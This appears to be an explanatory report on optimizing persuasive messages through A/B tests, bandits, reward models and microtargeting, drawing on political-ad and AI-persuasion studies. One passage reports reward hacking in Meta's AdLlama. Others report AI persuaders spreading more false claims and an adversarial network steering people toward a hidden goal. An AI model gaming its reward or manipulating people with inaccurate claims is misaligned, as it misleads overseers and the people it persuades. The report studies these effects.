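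Predicting such winners from the text alone was difficult. GPT-3.5 did no better than guessing, and GPT-4 picked the best headline about 38 percent of the time. A small Llama model that the researchers trained on Upworthy's past results reached 47 percent, which they considered only marginally better than chance.

Weak predictions are still useful as a starting point. Ye and colleagues treated each one like a small amount of past traffic. A predicted click rate of 1 percent might count as 1,000 showings with ten clicks, and real clicks gradually outweighed the prediction. They replayed the Upworthy data to compare this method with others. When there was little traffic, the method drew 8 to 9 percent more clicks than running an A/B test and then committing to the winner, and 6 to 7 percent more than a bandit algorithm that started with no predictions. With more traffic, its advantage shrank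 to 4 to 5 percent over the A/B test and 2 to 3 percent over the bandit algorithm.

These gains are modest for a method that had thousands of past tests to learn from. But the models were early ones, and newer models might predict clicks better.

### What political campaigns' own tests found

The value of testing many messages depends on σ, and a sender can't learn σ from one small test. The best evidence on political ads comes from *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024). The paper analyzed 146 experiments that 51 campaign organizations commissioned from Swayable, an ad-testing company, during the 2018 and 2020 US elections. The experiments covered 617 video ads and about 500,000 respondents. Each respondent watched either a political ad, which supported a Democrat or attacked a Republican, or an unrelated public service announcement (about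 texting while driving, for example), and then answered questions about the candidates.

The researchers had every experiment that met their criteria, whatever its result, so campaigns could not have hidden their failures. To estimate how much the ads' effects truly differed, the researchers measured how much the results varied and subtracted the variation expected from sampling error alone.

| Elections | Average effect on vote choice (points) | Standard deviation of true effects (points) | 95% interval for that standard deviation |
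|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.3 | 1.42 | 0.90 to 1.99 |
| 2020, below the presidency | 1.2 | 0.47 | 0.00 to 0.85 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.14 to 0.50 |

The article's text rounds the three standard deviations to 1.5, 0.5 and 0.3. For the 2020 races below the presidency, the interval includes zero, so the ads in those races may have been about equally persuasive. Averaged across the analyses, the standard deviation was about half the average effect, so an ad one standard deviation above the mean would be about 50 percent more persuasive than a typical one.

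A small test captures only part of that. The experiments compared about four ads each, and in the presidential race about 700 people saw each ad. If individual responses varied as much as in the worked example, keeping the best of four ads would add about 0.18 points to a typical effect of 0.85, an increase of roughly a fifth.

Hewitt and colleagues found little evidence for general rules that would let campaigns skip testing. Research assistants recorded ad features that academics or consultants consider important, including tone, emotion, facts, testimonials and the kind of person speaking. Across 39 comparisons between elections, only one feature had a significant effect in the same direction each time. In 2020, "pushier" ads did more to improve voters' opinion of the candidate, but this did not carry over to vote choice. The assistants also agreed poorly on which ads were pushy, so even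 this rule would be hard to follow.

This doesn't prove the theories wrong, because campaigns produce only ads they expect to work, so the archive contains few examples of what consultants consider bad ideas. But a campaign choosing between finished ads faces the same limited range, and the theories were little help in choosing among them.

Professional experience doesn't seem to make people better at predicting which messages will persuade. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) compared the forecasts of political professionals with those of ordinary people. The professionals did no better at predicting which of 172 messages on 21 issues would persuade, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024).

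### Why testing favors rich campaigns

Hewitt and colleagues then simulated a typical US Senate campaign to see how much it should spend on testing. They assumed that untested advertising costs $200 per vote gained, that each ad costs $15,000 to produce, and that each test respondent costs $2.50. Given the differences they had found between ads, the best strategy was to spend about 10 to 13 percent of the media budget on producing and testing ads. If all ads had been almost equally good, the best amount would have been zero.

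Compared with spending everything on untested ads, testing gained 1,581 votes for a campaign with $1 million and 15,197 for one with $5 million, almost ten times as many votes on five times the budget. At $200 per vote, the campaigns would have won 5,000 and 25,000 votes without testing, so testing added 32 percent for the smaller campaign and 61 percent for the larger.

A rich campaign can afford to test more ads on more people, so it finds a better winner, and it can then show that winner to more voters. Making an ad 30 percent more persuasive does little for a campaign that can barely afford to run the ad.

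Generative AI could narrow the first advantage. At $15,000 per ad, ten ads cost $150,000, which is more than the smaller campaign should spend on testing in total. If AI made the ads almost free, the same campaign could spend $100,000 on 40,000 respondents. But it would still reach fewer voters with the winning ad, and a test on 100,000 people would still cost $250,000.

The simulation assumes that an ad that does 50 percent better than another in a survey also does 50 percent better on television, even though both ads have smaller effects there. Hewitt and colleagues say they know of no test of this assumption. The simulation also assumes that the best ads in a test remain the best for the rest of the campaign. Their reanalysis of earlier studies offers some support for this, since issue ads that did well in one test tended to do well again six months later. Four of the eight authors have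 a financial interest in Swayable, which sells this kind of testing, although the academic authors had the right to publish whatever they found.

### Letting a reward model choose

Every method so far needs people to react to each message, or at least to its parts. A reward model reduces that need. The sender collects responses once, trains a model to predict them, then uses the model's scores to choose among messages nobody has read.

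*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of this idea. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political positions, such as reaching net-zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food and fuel cost more. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. People rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the control group mostly chatted with an AI about topics such as cats and dogs.

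Conversation was more persuasive than a written message. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, and talking with GPT-4o moved them 2.9 points more than the message did. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the conversation's effect remained.

To build the reward model, the researchers made partial copies of 56,283 conversations from the first experiment, one ending at each turn. They then trained a version of GPT-4o to predict, from the conversation so far, how persuaded the person would be at the end. In the later experiments, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and the person saw only the one the reward model scored highest.

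This is again a matter of keeping the best of K variants, with the reward model's errors taking the place of sampling error. The gain formula can be rewritten as

expected gain = σ × ρ × m(K)

where ρ is the correlation between a candidate's score and its true effect. Extra candidates no longer use up respondents, so the sender can increase K for the price of the tokens. But m(K) is only 1.63 for 12 candidates and 1.87 for 20, so the differences between candidates and the quality of the scores matter more.

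Choosing the best reply added 2.32 points to an average effect of 7.3 for two open-weights Llama models. Hackenburg and colleagues report that the smaller model went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. Training the Llama models instead to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful earlier conversations added only 0.26 points, which could be due to chance.

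For models that AI companies had already trained extensively, including GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, the reward model added only 0.63 points to an average of 9.8. It made no measurable difference in the second experiment and added 0.80 points in the third, where it chose from 20 candidates instead of 12.

The researchers suggest that this is because these models write more uniform replies. If all 12 candidates make the same argument in slightly different words, σ is close to zero, and picking the best one gains almost nothing, even with a perfect reward model. If the reward model was equally accurate for both kinds of reply, the gains would imply that the companies' models varied only about a quarter as much as the Llama models. This estimate is rough because each conversation involved several choices. The stronger models may also have been closer to the limit of how much a short conversation can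 persuade people.

All the candidates in a conversation came from the same prompt, which made them more alike. The researchers had randomly assigned each conversation one of eight prompts, such as telling stories, appealing to moral values or presenting facts, so the reward model could not choose between those approaches. They expect that letting it choose the approach would work better. A sender who wants a useful set of candidates should therefore ask for different arguments, not the same one 12 times.

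Personalization added less than any of the main alternatives. The researchers gave some of the models each person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, trained Llama models on conversations that included such details, and gave the reward model facts such as age and party. On average, these methods added the 0.43 points cited earlier (95 percent interval 0.22 to 0.64) to a baseline of 8.5, and none added more than one point. By comparison, a model trained with ten times as much computing power would be expected to gain 1.59 points, and two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in how OpenAI trained them after the initial stage were 3.50 points apart.

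### More facts, and more false ones

Telling the model to use facts and evidence was the most effective of the eight prompts, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to moral values and "deep canvassing", which starts by drawing out the other person's views, both did worse than that basic instruction.

Hackenburg and colleagues counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. Across the prompts, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effect across experimental conditions, and 75 percent among the companies' own models. The reward model also seems to have selected for such claims, since using it added 1.15 per conversation for the Llama models.

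The researchers randomized the prompts but not the number of claims, and a prompt that asks for evidence may also change a model's tone or confidence. Adding one more statistic to a message therefore won't necessarily gain 0.30 points. But participants assigned to the fact-heavy prompt were also more likely to say they had learned a lot, which supports the idea that information matters.

Many of the extra claims were false. The researchers had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81 percent of the claims accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, accuracy was 62 percent when the prompt asked for facts and 78 percent with the other prompts. Asking for facts also lowered GPT-4.5's accuracy, from 70 to 56 percent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 percent in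 another. Choosing replies with the reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, while training them to imitate successful conversations raised it by 4.9 points.

False claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive than when they told it to use facts. And conditions with more false claims were not more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. A model that tries to produce 25 facts in nine minutes may run out of true ones it can recall.

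Finally, the researchers estimated what a sender could achieve by combining the best model, prompt, training method and personalization. So that luck would not inflate the estimate, they used one part of the data to predict which combinations would work best and another to measure how well they did. The 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive moved people by an average of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all conditions. The average was 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. The AI made an average of 22.5 checkable claims per conversation in this group of 500, and 30 percent of them were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16 percent across all conditions.

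## Learning which message works on which person

A test on a crowd shows which message does best on average. A particular person might respond better to a different one, but the sender has little evidence of which, because one person can read only so many emails.

### Why a sender can't test one person like a crowd

Suppose the bird charity wants to tell an email with a 2 percent click rate from one with a 3 percent click rate. It has to send each email about n times, where

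n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two click rates. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 percent significance level, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, which is called its power. The test needs about 3,800 sends of each email. The charity can reach that number in a morning with its 100,000 supporters, but testing both emails on a single supporter, at one email a day, would take almost 21 years.

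Larger differences take fewer messages to detect. Telling a 30 percent reply rate from a 50 percent one takes about 90 messages of each kind, or six months of daily messages to one person. The charity's emails differ by far less than that.

Both calculations also assume that the person's responses don't change over time. But a supporter who gave on Monday is less likely to give on Tuesday, and the tenth email about nesting sites is less interesting than the first. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (Song, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial called HeartSteps in which phone prompts raised people's step counts immediately, but the gains shrank over time. A voter casts only one vote in an election, so a campaign can't measure that outcome repeatedly.

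Senders get around the shortage by borrowing evidence from similar people. One simple method is to mix a supporter's own record with her group's:

estimated rate = (her gifts + k × group's rate) / (her emails + k)

The number k sets how many emails' worth of evidence the group's rate counts for. Suppose open-day visitors give in response to 4 percent of emails, k is 50, and one visitor has given once after five emails. Her own response rate is 20 percent, but the estimate is (1 + 2) / (5 + 50), or 5.5 percent. The more alike the people in a group are, the larger k should be. For a long time, the estimate mostly describes people like her, so the charity is mostly choosing emails that suit her group.

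### How a contextual bandit learns

A contextual bandit automates this borrowing. Many versions use Thompson sampling, a method that tries each variant about as often as the evidence suggests it might be the best. For the charity, one round would go like this:

1. **Features:** The system looks up facts about the supporter, such as how she joined and when she last gave.
2. **Beliefs:** For each email, it has an estimate of how likely someone with those features is to give, and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is.
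3. **Random draw:** It draws one plausible value for each email from the range that the evidence allows.
4. **Choice:** It sends the email with the highest draw.
5. **Response:** It records whether she gives.
6. **Update:** It adjusts the estimates for that email, which changes the odds for the next supporter who resembles her.

Suppose the charity has sent open-day visitors 200 emails about the volunteers, which brought in 8 gifts, and 100 emails about the single bird, which brought in 3. The rates are 4 and 3 percent, but both are very uncertain. If the system represents the uncertainty in each rate as a bell curve around the observed value, the draw for the single bird will be the higher one about a third of the time, so about a third of the next visitors will get that email. After ten times as many emails with the same rates, only about one visitor in 13 will get it. The random draw therefore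 makes the system experiment less as results accumulate.

With many features, the system can't keep a separate tally for every kind of supporter, so it usually fits an equation such as

predicted response to message a = β·x + γₐ + δₐ·x

where x is the list of the person's features. The first term, β·x, covers how those features affect her response to any message, and γₐ is how well message a does in general. The last term, δₐ·x, covers how her features change her response to message a in particular. Only the last term makes the choice personal. A generous supporter has a high β·x, but it is equally high for every email, so it drops out when the system compares them.

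The bandit can choose an approach, such as stressing the benefits of exercise, and a language model can turn it into a message that fits what the person has just written about their day. Or the language model can choose the approach from a list and then write the message. Song and colleagues tested both arrangements with GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. They point out that using the bandit provides an explicit rule for choosing and takes fewer tokens, since the prompt doesn't have to describe every approach.

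When a model writes a new message each time, however, the bandit learns which approaches work rather than which texts. A weak response may mean that the approach was wrong for the person or that the model wrote the message badly, and the bandit can't distinguish the two. A model can also help before the first message goes out. Song and colleagues cite work by Alamdari and colleagues that used responses simulated by a language model to set a bandit's starting estimates, so that it wasted fewer early messages.

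### When it pays to choose for each person

Even when people respond very differently, a sender may have no reason to send them different messages. In the table below, half the charity's supporters are open-day visitors and half joined online. The percentages are the shares who give.

| Email | Open-day visitors | Joined online | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 5% | 2% | 3.5% |
| Single bird, if both groups prefer the volunteers | 4% | 1% | 2.5% |
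| Single bird, if the groups' preferences differ | 3% | 3% | 3.0% |

Open-day visitors are much more generous in the first two rows, yet the charity should send everyone the email about the volunteers. With the numbers in the third row, it should send online supporters the one about the single bird. That would raise the overall rate from 3.5 to 4.0 percent. In general,

gain from choosing per person = average of each person's best response − best average response to any one message

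A sender who knew every response in advance could never lose by personalizing, because it could always send everyone the same message. A real sender has to estimate who prefers what, so the winner's curse applies separately in every group. It is worse in small groups, where a sender can easily replace a good general message with one that only seemed better.

Finding a difference in preferences between groups also takes more data than finding the better message. Detecting a one-point gap between two emails took about 7,600 recipients in total. Detecting that this gap is one point larger among open-day visitors than among online supporters takes about 30,600, four times as many, because the charity is comparing two uncertain gaps.

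Guessing which message will work on someone is a poor substitute for data. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, argues that people are bad at setting aside their own reaction to an ad when they judge how it will affect people unlike them. But Coppock, Hill and Vavreck analyzed 59 experiments on political ads in 2020 and found that the ads' effects varied little from person to person or from ad to ad. If that were true everywhere, choosing ads for each person would be a waste of effort. The political scientist Musashi Jacobs-Harukawa replies that party was the only viewer trait they tested, and that combinations of traits might reveal larger differences.

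### Choosing among finished ads

*Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2023) is the best test of that possibility. It compared the targeted ad with the best single ad, which a competent campaign would otherwise use. The ads were ready-made, so the experiment tested ad selection, not tailored writing.

MIT News' *Study* describes research done in two phases. In the first, more than 23,000 people took part in experiments on two US policy issues, the Citizenship Act of 2021 and a universal basic income. Some read only basic information about the policy, and others watched one of many video ads. The researchers used the results to train a model that predicted which ad would work best on someone with particular traits. In the second phase, they randomly assigned more than 5,000 other people to a control group, a random ad,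 the best ad from the first phase, or the ad the model picked for them. The model used one to four traits, including party, age and moral values.

According to Druckman's (2023) summary in *Persuasive Political Targeting*, the targeted ads were about 70 percent more persuasive than the best single ad and 200 percent more persuasive than an arbitrary one, averaged over the two issues. If an arbitrary ad moved opinion by one point, the best single ad would have moved it by about 1.8 points and the targeted ads by 3. So crowd testing accounts for some of the improvement over an arbitrary ad, and matching ads to people accounts for more.

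Seventy percent is a large advantage for targeting, but it is an average across two policies, and MIT News reports that the advantage varied substantially between them. Druckman reports that in a second experiment, where the ads covered many different issues, targeting was no more persuasive than the best single message.

Using one trait also worked as well as using several, as it did in Hackenburg and Margetts's test of tailored messages. Perhaps a single trait such as party captures most of what matters. But there may have been too little training data to show what the other traits could add. Druckman counts 26 messages, so even 23,000 people works out to fewer than 900 per message. Dividing them into three party groups leaves fewer than 300 in each, and splitting each group into four age bands leaves about 75. A model doesn't have to divide people up so crudely, but there is still little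 data on how each message works on people with a particular combination of traits.

David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that this shortage is worse in politics than in commerce. A platform that sells widgets can keep improving its choices because it finds out who bought one, but a campaign rarely finds out whether an ad changed someone's mind or vote. It could run surveys like this one to train its model, but it would have to pay for them, and a small campaign would struggle to recruit 23,000 people.

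In *Does Microtargeting Work?*, Jacobs-Harukawa tested targeting during the 2020 US presidential campaign. On October 28, six days before the election, 1,500 people each watched one randomly chosen ad from a set of five real ads attacking Joe Biden. The ads covered subjects such as gun rights, veterans and Hunter Biden. A standard machine-learning model learned to predict how favorably each person would see Biden after each ad, using nine traits such as age, race, state and party. Less than an hour later, another 900 people began the survey, and each saw the ad that the model predicted would most harm their opinion of Biden.

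Targeting made no significant difference to Democrats, to Republicans or to the sample as a whole. Among the 586 people who had no party and had not yet voted, the targeted group was 8.7 percentage points more likely to dislike Biden and 7.1 points less likely to plan to vote for him. The study tested three outcomes in each of three party groups, and only these two of the nine results were significant. Jacobs-Harukawa had predicted that party would matter, so this was not just a search for any group with a significant result. But the vote result fell just short of significance in one alternative analysis (P = 0.08).

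The two groups also took the survey one after the other, instead of being split at random. Jacobs-Harukawa found no sign that their traits differed, but the groups could still have differed in ways that nobody measured.

The comparison also favored targeting, because the untargeted group saw ads at random. Jacobs-Harukawa estimates that 98 percent of the effect among unaligned voters came from matching ads to people, and very little from showing the stronger ads more often. This is evidence that the best ad differed between people, but it doesn't show how much a campaign would gain over showing everyone the strongest ad, because no group saw only that ad. Jacobs-Harukawa's calculation that the effect could have flipped Arizona exaggerates what targeting adds, since a campaign wouldn't otherwise pick its ads at random. The calculation also doesn't allow for the effect wearing off before people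 vote.

A British experiment produced a less favorable result for targeting. In *Nano-targeting or mass appeal, what makes persuasive climate communications?*, Sorace, Robinson and colleagues (2025) tested climate messages made of two opening lines and five policies on matters such as energy, homes and transport. In March 2025, a representative sample of UK adults chose between two messages at a time, with the parts varied at random. The researchers then combined the most popular version of each part into a single message for everyone. They also built personalized messages for a new sample, using a model trained on the first sample's choices to predict which combination each person would like.

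The popular message meant for everyone raised support for net-zero policies from 42 percent in the control group to 52 percent, and clearly beat the individual messages overall. The individual messages did better only among people who already supported climate action. A perfect model would have done at least as well as the popular message, since it could have given that message to everyone. The most likely explanation is error in the individual predictions, because each part of the popular message was based on the whole sample's choices, while the model had to predict how each new person's tastes differed from the average.

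Messages that the model predicted people would dislike reduced support by more than the ones it predicted they would like increased it. Sorace and colleagues conclude that targeting may be more useful to a policy's opponents than to its supporters. An opponent could show each person only the part of a climate plan that person resents, such as a tax or a ban, without saying anything false.

### Adapting to an individual over time

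Each of these experiments used a model trained on other people, and none learned from one person's repeated responses. Persuasion profiles were an early attempt to do that. *Heterogeneity in the Effects of Online Persuasion* (Kaptein and Eckles, 2012) examined strategies such as citing an expert or saying what other people had chosen. People's responses to these strategies differed by more than the strategies' average effects. A strategy that helped overall could therefore put some people off, and a sender could gain by recording which strategies worked on each person.

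*Adaptive Persuasive Systems* (Kaptein, de Ruyter and colleagues, 2012) tested this with text messages meant to reduce snacking. The researchers used a questionnaire to measure how susceptible 73 people were to different strategies, then sent them messages for two weeks. People cut down more when the strategy matched their profile than when the researchers chose it at random or mismatched it on purpose. Like Jacobs-Harukawa's experiment, this one had no group that received the single strategy that worked best on average. The profiles came from the questionnaire, so the experiment also didn't test whether a system could learn them from people's past responses.

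A newer health experiment did let the system learn. Song and colleagues sent people one message a day for four weeks to encourage them to walk more. Of the 93 people who enrolled, 54 took part actively, most of them students or others connected with a university. Each day they answered questions about things like their confidence and wrote a few lines about how things were going. A computer then randomly picked one of five methods for that day's message, so each person received messages from different methods over the month.

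Each message used one of four techniques: asking people to track their own activity, stressing the benefits of exercise, stressing the harms of inactivity, or comparing them with others. People rated the message's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and those ratings were the bandits' only feedback.

| What chose the technique | What supplied the text | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Fixed template | 2.62 |
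| Bandit | Fixed template | 2.76 |
| Language model | Language model | 3.79 |
| Language model with the person's recent history | Language model | 3.89 |
| Bandit | Language model | 3.79 |

The language model's messages scored about a point higher than the templates, but adding a bandit to the model produced no measurable gain. Hofer, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility*, interviewed nine of the participants to find out why. People wanted messages that responded to what they had written, which the templates couldn't do. One participant, who had written at length and got a stock reply, complained, "I gave this whole message for like nothing." The templates were also much shorter, which may have lowered their ratings regardless of their content.

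Without the bandit, the language model stressed the benefits of exercise 60 to 70 percent of the time, and people rated that technique highest on average. The bandits used the four techniques more evenly, so more of their messages relied on weaker ones. But the variety had some value. Several participants told Hofer and colleagues that they had discovered approaches they would never have picked, and one said that being compared with others could help or hurt depending on her mood that day. If the best technique changes with a person's mood, a profile built over months won't fully capture which message will work.

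The bandits in this experiment had little chance to learn about individuals, so I don't think it shows that such learning is useless. Each bandit had fewer than 200 ratings, pooled from everyone, to compare four techniques. The average participant supplied about 17 ratings, or three or four for each method. The equation that Song and colleagues print for the bandit also has no δₐ·x term. If the software followed that equation, the bandit could learn which technique people liked best on average but not which technique suited whom. Adding the term for three personal features and four techniques would have required estimating at least nine more numbers from the same few ratings.

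Song and colleagues did look for such patterns in all 941 ratings after the experiment. They tested whether people's confidence, responsiveness to others or focus on gains or losses changed which technique they preferred. None of the results was statistically significant. The preferences may not depend on these features, or the effects may have been too small to detect with 54 people.

The main comparison is uncertain for the same reason. After adjusting for technique, mood and other factors, Song and colleagues estimate that adding the bandit raised the language model's ratings by 0.20 points. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.45, so the bandit may have had no effect or raised ratings by nearly half a point. An experiment with that much error has an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain only if it is at least about 0.35 points. Four weeks is also too short to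 show whether a profile becomes more useful over a year or whether people tire of the messages.

The ratings also don't show whether anyone walked more. Only 28 people completed a questionnaire on their motivation both before and after the experiment, and none of the changes in their answers remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions. Many of the students completed the second questionnaire during their final exam period.

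The clearest demonstration that a machine can steer individuals comes from laboratory games, where each person makes many choices and the machine has data on every one. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) first trained a neural network to imitate how people choose in simple games. They then trained a second network, the adversary, to manipulate the first, which gave the adversary far more practice than real volunteers could have provided. They then tested the adversary on new people.

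In one game, people repeatedly chose between two options, each of which sometimes gave a reward. The adversary's hidden goal was to get them to choose a particular one. It could decide when each option gave a reward, but it had to give both options the same number of rewards overall. By timing the rewards to fit each person's previous choices, it got people to choose the target option about 70 percent of the time.

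The adversary overcame the shortage of evidence by training on simulated people before it encountered real ones, then adapting to each person's choices as they made them. A sender of persuasive messages could use the same method, but would need a simulation that predicts people's responses to messages as well as this one predicted their choices in a game. The sender would also get far less feedback. A player makes a choice every few seconds and always learns immediately whether it was rewarded, while a charity's supporter may ignore an email for reasons unrelated to its content.

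## What counts as success in the test, and why it can reward deception

A sender often can't see the result it wants, such as a changed mind or a vote. It then has to choose a proxy, a response it can measure, and the loop selects whatever messages raise that proxy.

### Fast signals and slow ones

| Signal | How soon it arrives | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | Seconds to hours | Almost nothing | Whether the person believed the message or acted on it |
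| Reply or reaction | Minutes to days | Little, but few people leave one | What the silent majority thought |
| Purchase or gift | Hours to weeks | Little to record, but rare, so a test needs many recipients | Whether the person would have paid anyway |
| Survey answer | Hours to days | About $2.50 per person | Whether the opinion lasts or affects behavior |
| Prediction by a model | Seconds | A fraction of a cent, plus the data to train it | Whatever its training data missed, plus its own errors |

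The survey price is the one Hewitt and colleagues assumed for testing campaign ads.

Senders tend to measure success by clicks because clicks are plentiful. Suppose 3 percent of people who see an ad click on it and 0.1 percent buy something. Detecting a variant that gets 10 percent more clicks would take about 53,000 viewers per variant, by the formula in the previous section, while detecting one that gets 10 percent more purchases would take about 1.6 million.

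But a message can get more clicks than another and still persuade people less. Suppose the bird charity wants the public to oppose building on a marsh. Its first post asks readers to guess which local bird is about to lose its home. Five percent click, and the linked article raises their opposition by an average of 6 points on a 100-point scale. The other 95 percent don't change their views, so the average effect is 0.05 × 6, or 0.3 points. The second post says that the marsh holds floodwater that would otherwise reach 900 houses. Only 1 percent click, because the post has already made its point, but it raises opposition by an average of 1 point among everyone who sees it. The first post gets five times as many clicks but has less than a third of the effect. A loop that selects for clicks would therefore teach the charity's model to leave the argument out of the post.

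### When the platform chooses the readers

A test can also mislead when its variants reach different kinds of people. The charity's software decides at random who gets which email, but on Facebook, Meta's delivery system chooses who sees each ad.

In an A/B test, the platform first runs a proper experiment by randomly making half the audience eligible for ad A and half for ad B. But only some eligible people see an ad, and the platform picks them through auctions that weigh each advertiser's bid and each person's predicted response. Each ad therefore goes to the people in its half who seem likely to respond to it, so the two ads can reach different kinds of people. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, call this divergent delivery and show that it can make the worse ad win.

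Their example is a landscaper who tests an ad about how attractive native plants look against one about how little water they need. Suppose people respond at these rates:

| Ad | Nature lovers | Craft lovers | Nature lovers' share of viewers | Overall response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive plants | 5% | 2% | 20% | 2.6% |
| Saving water | 4% | 1% | 80% | 3.4% |

The ad about attractive plants does better with both groups. The ad about water still wins the test, because the platform showed it mostly to nature lovers, who respond more to either ad. The landscaper can't correct for this, since the platform reports results by age and gender but not by the interests it used to choose viewers.

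Braun and Schwartz ran into the problem in 2018, when they tested recruitment ads for the City of Detroit on Facebook. Women made up 52.2 percent of the people who saw ads for a domestic violence unit and 47.4 percent of those who saw ads for patrol officers. The difference is modest, but gender is one of the few traits an advertiser can check.

Meta can check many more. In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025), Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, most of whom work for the company, examined 181,890 A/B tests. They compared the people who saw each variant on traits such as age and gender, and on the figures that Meta's system uses to predict how people respond to ads. If delivery had been random, about 5 percent of these comparisons would have shown a statistically significant difference by chance, but 25 percent did. They found no such imbalance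 in 3,204 "lift tests", which compare people eligible to see an ad with a random group from whom Meta withholds it.

Burtch and colleagues defend divergent delivery as intentional, because it lets advertisers see how each ad will perform under normal conditions. That is a good defense if the charity plans to keep running the winning ad on Facebook, but not if it wants to use the winning argument in its emails or to train a model on what people find convincing. The same steering also helps fraudsters, because the platform shows their ads to the people most likely to click on them.

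An advertiser can reduce the imbalance by giving both ads the same objective, audience, budget and bids, and by fixing where they appear instead of letting Meta decide. Only three of the 181,890 tests met all the conditions. The researchers found 17 more over a longer period, and none of the 20 showed an imbalance, but 20 tests are too few to guarantee that the settings always work.

Even a balanced A/B test counts only the responses that Meta can link to an ad, and these include responses from people who would have given anyway. A lift test leaves those people out, but Braun and Schwartz point out that comparing the lift of two ads brings back the problem that each ad reached a different audience.

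### Training a writer on clicks

Meta has also used clicks to train the model that writes the ads. Its Text Generation tool takes an advertiser's text and suggests other versions, and the advertiser can edit them and run up to five. The first models behind the tool imitated examples of good rewriting. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes their successor, AdLlama, which Meta trained to get clicks.

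They started with old ads for which advertisers had written several texts by hand and kept everything else the same, including the picture and the targeting. This gave them about 7 million pairs of texts, with a record of which one had the higher click rate. They then trained a reward model to give each text a score r, so that

probability that text 1 gets the higher click rate = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

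When the scores are equal, each option in a pair has a 50 percent chance of winning, and a one-point lead raises that chance to 73 percent. On pairs it had not seen, the reward model picked the winner about 57 percent of the time, which is not much better than a coin toss. In the earlier formula for choosing with a reward model, this corresponds to a correlation ρ of roughly 0.2.

Next came reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. AdLlama, which has 7 billion parameters and is small by current standards, wrote ad texts and learned to maximize

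reward model's score − β × drift from the original model − α × length

The numbers β and α set the size of the penalties. The drift penalty keeps the writing close to what the model produced before, and the length penalty counters AdLlama's tendency to write longer and longer ads. After a certain amount of training, the scores kept rising while the ads became repetitive or irrelevant. This is called reward hacking: AdLlama learned to produce ads that the reward model mistakenly scored highly. Jiang and colleagues therefore used an earlier version of AdLlama, which they chose with the help of a second reward model and some human ratings.

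The AdLlama test ran from February 16 to April 25, 2024, on 34,849 US advertisers. Half got AdLlama and half got the best imitation model. AdLlama raised advertisers' click-through rate by 6.7 percent, from about 3.1 to 3.3 percent of views (P = 0.03). The reported standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.7 to 13 percent, so the true gain could be tiny or nearly twice the estimate.

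Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5 percent more variations, although they didn't create more ads. Meta's delivery system favors the variations that perform best, so some of the extra clicks may have come from giving it more variations to choose from. And because the test compared AdLlama with another AI model, it doesn't show how AdLlama compares with human writers.

The test also doesn't show that advertisers sold more. Jiang and colleagues, all current or former Meta employees, call the click rate a proxy for purchases and say they used it because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal. Suppose an ad gets a million views and 2 percent of the people who click on it buy something. At the old click rate, 31,000 clicks produce 620 sales. At the new one, 33,000 clicks produce 660, but only if the extra visitors are as likely to buy as the others. If none of the extra visitors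 buy, sales stay at 620 and the share of visitors who buy falls to about 1.9 percent. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless call the result a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment.

### Asking a model instead of people

Meta could train AdLlama because it had billions of past views. A sender without such data might ask a language model to play the role of the audience, with a prompt such as "Which headline would you click on?"

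In November 2026, Jung and An tested this against real clicks in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*. They took 2,892 pairs of headlines from the Upworthy headline tests, which Ye and colleagues had also used. The headlines in each pair were for the same article, and their click rates clearly differed. Jung and An gave some models only a prompt and first trained others on the clicks from earlier tests.

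| What made the prediction | Winners picked |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, a small open-weights model, asked as a reader | 53.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown ten similar pairs with the answers | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked once | 72.1% |
| Simple text classifier trained on clicks | About 75% |
| Qwen3-0.6B trained on clicks | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-8B trained on clicks | 86.5% |

A 0.6-billion-parameter model trained on real clicks outperformed a far larger model that wasn't. Simulated audiences therefore work best for senders who already have thousands of results from real people.

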